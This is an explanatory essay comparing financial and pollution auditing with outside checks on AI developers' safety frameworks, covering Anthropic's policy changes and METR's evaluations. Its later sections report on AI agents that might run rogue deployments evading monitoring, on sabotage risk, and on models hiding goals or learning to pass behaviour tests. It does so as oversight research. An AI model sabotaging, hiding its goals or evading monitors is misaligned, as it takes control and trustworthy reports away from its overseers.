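The board must inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, mostly by risk and sometimes at random, and read the auditor's working papers. The law requires a public report on each inspection of a public-company auditor. The report does not name the clients, so investors can learn that a firm did a poor audit but not whose accounts it audited. The board also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, and publishes them only if the firm has failed to deal with them by then. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two old reports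 for this reason.

A firm that breaks the rules can be fined or lose the registration it needs to audit public companies. The act also bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its fee, which managers had often done before. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. This makes it harder for a partner to build a career on one client, as some Andersen partners had on Enron, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms from time to time, and Duflo and colleagues note that the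 act did not require this.

Firms also had a new reason to cheat, since a bad inspection report could embarrass them. KPMG, one of the four big firms left after Andersen's collapse, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Its staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on staff exams.

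### Fewer deficiencies and a weaker board

The most closely watched figure in an inspection report is the share of audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

| Audit firm | Deficient in 2023 inspections | Deficient in 2024 inspections | Deficient in 2025 inspections |
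|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. In 2025, inspectors looked at 64 audits from each firm and found 20 of the 256 deficient, or 8%. An auditor who checked too little may still have approved accurate accounts, and the PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on Deloitte that most findings do not necessarily imply a material error.

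A falling deficiency rate could mean that auditors have improved, or that inspectors have become more lenient or picked easier audits. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, formerly a lawyer at the board for 12 years, is sceptical. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14% and 17%, and that a fall as large as the actual one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times.

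Kramer's calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot distinguish between better audits and softer inspections. He suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this is speculation. A firm sees its report in draft and has 30 days to contest it. The board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. EY's rate also fell the most. The board's new chairman spent 40 years at EY before he retired in 2019 (SEC, 2026), and Kramer wants to know whether the chairman and other former EY staff stayed out of decisions about the firm.

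The longer record gives some support to both sides. The Big Four's deficiency rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and it more than doubled by 2022. Audits may have worsened that fast, but stricter inspections could also explain part of the rise. Inspectors still judged a third of BDO's and Grant Thornton's audits deficient in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms. These figures do not rule out Kramer's suspicion, because he thinks the leniency may apply only to the biggest firms. The drafts that would settle the question are confidential by law.

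The board has lost some of its political protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC forced out the board's chair that July and named a largely new board in January 2026. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Kramer quotes a large law firm's advice that "there has never been a better time" to contest inspection findings.

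In March 2026 the SEC began hiring for a group that will investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that this group could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. The change might help, because the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant says that firms prolong them to delay the publicity. But the PCAOB has not given up enforcement. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

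The Public Oversight Board depended on the accountants for its money, whereas its successor, the PCAOB, depends on the SEC. Public funding has kept the audit firms from cutting off the PCAOB's money, but a government that wants lighter regulation can shrink the PCAOB.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Deficiency rates are a poor measure of the board's effect because the board produces them itself, so researchers have looked for outside evidence. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States and use auditors in their own countries, and some of those countries, including China, refused to let the board's inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors who faced inspection with auditors who did not, all of whom had clients on the American market.

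The auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting profits to look better. These differences were absent before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that the two groups of countries just had different kinds of auditor. However, auditors who fear inspectors might give too many warnings, so the additional warnings were not necessarily accurate.

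*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines whether public inspection of auditors made investors trust companies' accounts more. If investors trust a company's profit figures more, its share price should react more strongly when it announces them. The inspections began to affect different companies at different times, and the paper found that price reactions grew after they did. This is good evidence that public inspection made accounts more credible, which the old peer reviews had been meant to do. However, the study measures investors' trust, which can be misplaced.

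Neither study tests what would happen if companies no longer chose and paid their auditors, because the United States has never tried it.

### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced third-party audits in 1996 because government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each year, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years running and could lose its certificate for a false report.

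Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial, starting in 2009, at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, whom it could not replace. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, an idea that some proposals for AI assessors borrow. The researchers had raised the money for the pool, so the trial did not test whether plants would willingly pay into one.

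The new system also included back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and repeated a random 20% of the readings to see whether the auditor had told the truth. The auditors knew that back-checks might happen but not where. In the second year their pay depended on the results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

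Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously low.

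Across all pollutants, the back-checks put about 44% of readings at these plants over the limit, and auditors had reported roughly two thirds of those as compliant. If auditors never failed a compliant reading, a reading they reported as compliant had a 34% chance of actually being over the limit. The same calculation for the new system gives about 8%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

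Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where they did not need to please the plant. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is because accurate reports gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half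 times the limit.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

### Which part of the new system worked

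The trial compared the whole package with the old system, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay would have needed 16 groups. With 473 plants, each group would have had about 30, too few to measure much.

Under the new system, the pollution levels that auditors reported declined through the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began in the second. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The bonus may have caused the jump, but no auditors went through the second year of the new system without it, so something else that changed at the same time could have been the cause. Back-checks also seem to have mattered by themselves. Late in the trial, auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that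 somebody might check those audits too.

The parts probably depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency will find work even if back-checks sometimes catch it. An auditor assigned at random may still invent measurements if it is paid too little to take them. An auditor paid generously from a central pool may still take a bribe if nobody is likely to discover the false report. A government that copied only the cheapest part could easily get much less than the 80% reduction.

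Gujarat adopted most of the reforms tested in the trial. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts in 2012, and put all three into effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot steer a plant towards a friendly auditor, and J-PAL says the plants pay a fixed fee. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually learn to collude.

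India's national government has since adopted random assignment too, but its rules have gaps. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), leave audit fees to later guidelines. An auditor's tasks under the rules also include audits commissioned by the company. The National Productivity Council, which the government chose in March 2026 to register and monitor the auditors, had not begun taking applications by June.

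### From pollution readings to judgements about risk

The Gujarat auditors had an unusually simple job. They checked whether particulates exceeded 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and a second team with the same equipment could repeat the reading a few days later. Pollution varies from day to day, but hardly enough to explain why auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The researchers could therefore distinguish lying from honest error across many plants, and pay auditors for accuracy.

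Much of a financial audit involves opinions about the future, such as how many borrowers will repay a bank, and two honest accountants can disagree about these. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to give the conventional answer, even after noticing something the other was likely to miss. PCAOB inspectors avoid part of this problem by checking whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion, instead of forming their own opinion of the accounts.

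Random assignment would also cost more in a complicated business. A pollution auditor can learn a textile plant in a day, while a new financial auditor may need months to understand a bank's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which might make the auditor less independent.

AI audits contain both kinds of work. A second team with the same model and settings could repeat a test of how many hacking tasks the model completes, and a large gap between the two results would need explaining. Whether a company's safeguards are strong enough to justify releasing that model is a question closer to the case of the bank's loans. Random assignment and payment from a pool could still help there, because they remove the auditor's reason to please the company even when no one can check the answer. Back-checks would help less, particularly if the second auditor saw only the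 same documents as the first. Andersen told Congress that Enron had withheld information about one of its partnerships, and another accountant with the same files would not have found it either.

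## The safety standards AI developers write for themselves

An outside auditor of a leading AI developer would have to start from a document that the developer wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal with the most severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies adopted them voluntarily, but some laws now require developers to publish a framework. OpenAI (2026) has written a separate document explaining how it meets those laws, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice.

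### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. According to the company's announcement, quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, a model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its own thresholds critical capability levels.

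OpenAI applied its thresholds to a model called Astra in August 2026. The company's tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this within a day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that wanted only reassuring results would probably not have published this one. But OpenAI also judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they generally don't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

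Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its thresholds by what a model would let people do. One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from the filters, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. Anthropic thinks AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence and its view of whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

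Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, then receive the report. Their approval is required only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

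The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect. Outsiders can see what changed, but they may not find out until the new version takes effect, and they cannot block it.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

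According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The table tracks that promise through later versions.

| Version | Date | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready |
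| 2.0 | October 2024 | The promise stays, but Anthropic replaces tests fixed in advance with an argument that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The promise stays, but security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise and keeps a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in other situations |

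The 2024 and 2025 changes left the promise in place but made it easier to meet. Anthropic made them because tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or raise alarms too early, and because it thought few employees could steal a model. But a company that argues its own case can more easily reach a convenient conclusion than one that must pass a test it specified in advance.

In 2026 Anthropic gave a different kind of reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quotes GovAI's reply that,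 by this logic, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts so far seem to lag behind.

The duty to delay applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A company in a close race with secretive competitors could therefore go a long time without having to delay anything.

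OpenAI had loosened its own rule a year earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium risk". Its new framework allowed it to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic had never hidden its power to amend the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Even so, a commitment is a weak basis for trust if the developer can withdraw it. West Germany, by contrast, bargained hard over nuclear safeguards before accepting them but could not rewrite them alone afterwards.

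Anthropic still delays some work voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its guardrails. The company also announced in a blog post that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. This rule is precise enough for an auditor with the right logs to find a breach. However, chief executive Dario Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post.

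### Defining the point at which AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has found it especially hard to define the threshold for automated research, which is meant to mark the point at which AI begins to improve itself dramatically. A company's models could reach it by replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They could also reach it if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup, and even faster progress seems likely to follow.

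Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use and their methods become three times as efficient. The "effective" scale of training then grows 9-fold in a normal year, and would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the results.

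Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 to make that distinction clear. On 8 July it narrowed the definition so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The change makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but its timing was awkward. METR, a non-profit evaluator, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to stay below the threshold, but a company that redefines a threshold as it gets close will find it hard to convince outsiders that this was not the reason.

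On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

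The difference affects when Anthropic must accept outside review. Its policy requires review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company judges to have crossed this threshold. If Anthropic expects to double the pace of progress but has no current model that crosses the threshold, it could argue that review is not yet required. The trust can ask for a review at any time, which provides some protection against that reading.

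### Outside assessments on the developer's terms

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how its members use third-party assessors. It divides the assessors' work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an assessor checks work the developer has already done. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level, the assessor might rerun the same tests with the same prompts and scoring. Assessors can also review the test's design, such as whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge. Or they can examine the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release the model.

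The forum acknowledges that each approach has weaknesses. To repeat a test, an assessor needs a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. A reviewer who studies only the design will miss mistakes in how the test was run. Someone who reads the safety argument learns how the safeguards should work, but not how they perform under attack.

Robustness assessments use the assessor's own methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards as a criminal would. These assessments are more likely to find problems that the developer did not know about or did not mention. In supplementation, outsiders lend expertise or staff that the developer lacks. This can improve the testing, but it is still a first-party check if the developer controls the work.

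The report leaves most choices to developers, including when to bring in assessors and how deep an assessment should go. The forum says it is describing its members' practices, not prescribing standards, since none yet exist. The report also excludes wider AI auditing and compliance with regulations. An assessor could therefore confirm every test result without learning whether managers had followed the company's framework.

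Evaluators have tried to set some terms of their own. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for their work and includes questions about conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra in five days. It reduced the scope of the work and ultimately had four days to do it.

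AEF-1 led SecureBio to disclose how little time it had, though it did not get SecureBio more. Readers can consider that when deciding how much to trust the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power, and that evaluators will gain some only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

### How Anthropic graded itself

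In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. On the page where it records changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the tasks used to test models' autonomy without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
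- In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for as models grew.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk to safety. This is easy to believe about a three-day delay, but harder for an outsider to judge about the weak tests, which could have made a model look less dangerous than it was.

The company dealt with most of the lapses by changing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It also began tracking the missing techniques to avoid repeating the problem. Some of these changes were probably sensible, because a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But an auditor comparing the company's conduct with the new policy would no longer find the old breaches.

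Anthropic also grades itself against a public list of safety goals. One was to build a system at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters. The goal was specific enough for someone else to repeat the comparison, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

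Anthropic intends to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like Responsible Care's certificates, the review will not cover outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written and circulated a risk report without deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the rest of a company follows its rules. They report to the board, so the managers whose work they check do not control what the board hears. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant took three years to reach the board of the plant's owner. Internal auditors also know the company's systems and work there all year, so they have a good chance of finding a model or an incident that nobody would mention to an outside auditor. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle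 too, because internal auditors already work for the company.

Anthropic already has some elements of this system. It promises regular internal reviews, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and updates the board on those reports quarterly. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. But its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes amendments and is one of the people who receive reports of breaches. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by letting staff report to other people, including a director if the complaint concerns the officer. A separate internal auditor could check the officer's decisions without having taken part in them.

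Internal auditors still depend on the company for their pay and promotion. A company can move an auditor who raises objections to other work, as Arthur Andersen did with Carl Bass. Directors may also want a profitable model released on time. An internal auditor makes the company more likely to find violations, but outsiders gain little assurance if the board keeps the findings private.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

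Six companies promised to have both internal and external checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were President Donald Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

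The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company then brings in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external checkers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

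Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

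Under the accord, a company could hire a friendly assessor for a week, keep the report private and plausibly claim to have complied. Critics can still hold companies to a minimum, since a signatory that never hired an outside assessor would clearly have broken its promise. The accord also says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

### Auditing before the science is settled

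Four days before the signing, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against rushing into audits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that auditors do not yet have much to verify about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to pass that test.

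Cotra thinks the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on every developer. To write them, people must first know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. She therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

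Publication would let developers learn from one another's methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and competitive reasons. It would also bring in scientists who have less to gain from faster development than the companies' employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because they would see the evidence behind each conclusion. Published evidence would serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's back-checks, although readers would still have to trust that the investigators had not made it up.

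Full openness is not realistic, and Cotra does not expect it. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Developers also have legitimate secrets, and publishing some evidence about safeguards would help people trying to defeat them.

The case for writing standards now is that people learn what is wrong with a rule by using it. Anthropic expects its recommendations for the industry to become more specific over time, and the Frontier Model Forum wants the science of evaluation to develop alongside longer-term standards. GovAI writes that voluntary frameworks have already served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The IAEA's figure for a "significant quantity" of plutonium may be too high, but critics could dispute it because the agency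 had stated it.

A premature standard does most harm when people take compliance as proof of safety, as at least one American court did with software for analysing DNA. That danger is a reason for auditors to limit what they claim from early audits, but not to put off all audits. Cotra herself considers auditing a valuable role for third parties. An auditor could already check whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model to work on its successors. A clean report would show the public that the company had kept a promise, but not that 14 days was long enough.

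## METR's assessments at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit where Cotra works, began as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications. By October 2026 it was the only outside evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic, and Anthropic could no longer veto its reports. But METR's access has grown faster than its ability to show the public what it found.

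### From informal tests to reviews of risk reports

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and it also tested Anthropic's Claude. When some people inferred from this that METR was an auditor, it replied on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, that nobody should think it had audited either model. The tests were informal pilots or joint research. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model.

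METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper assessment. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, that is, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. The version it tested was also worse at solving problems than the one OpenAI released, so a reassuring result would not have described the model the public used.

By 2025 METR was checking Anthropic's arguments as well as its models. In a pilot report, Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. Employees answered questions in writing and in interviews.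 METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests would not reveal bad goals if Opus 4 pursued them without spelling them out in its written reasoning, though METR thought this unlikely. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed three significant and nine minor issues. Because METR disclosed both counts, readers know that it first found more issues than the published review lists, whereas the PCAOB's draft inspection reports stay secret.

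Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR compared the full report with the public version and found that the cuts were small, clearly marked and justified. They covered topics such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Readers can't see the missing passages, but they can at least learn whether an outsider thought they mattered. However, METR had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith, and a company determined to mislead the reviewers could probably have done so.

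METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, without finding the conclusion itself false. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was of little use as evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

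This review is better evidence of METR's independence than its agreement in 2025, because METR criticised a company whose cooperation it needed. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so the criticism does not seem to have harmed it much.

### The Frontier Risk Report on four companies

A review of a company's risk report starts from what the company chose to write about. METR wanted to make its own assessments, and its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to estimate the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. METR first attempted this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

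Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR added its own tests and public sources. It also drew on an exercise at Anthropic in which one of its employees spent three weeks testing some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

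METR used this evidence to judge the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the companies' internal agents had the means to start one, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

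Brundage and colleagues warn against checking only flagship products, and METR avoided this by asking for internal models. But each company identified its own most capable model. METR, like the nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha before 1991, had no right to look for anything a participant had left out.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its unpublished details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish its evaluation.

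Any company could leave the project without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved its disclosures. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the report would still have covered four companies, and the industry would have looked safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

METR openly described how its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. METR stands by its conclusions, and these omissions may all have been minor, but only METR and the companies know how much it left out.

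### The dispute over editorial control

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to some of its systems and staff. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed a similar principle within days, and later that month Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House accord.

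Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to an article carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Precautions under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

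Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until the two sides had established a working relationship. Anthropic therefore disputed the account for METR but largely confirmed it for new evaluators. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, a week before the company announced its terms.

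Anthropic had some reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target for hackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing some public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

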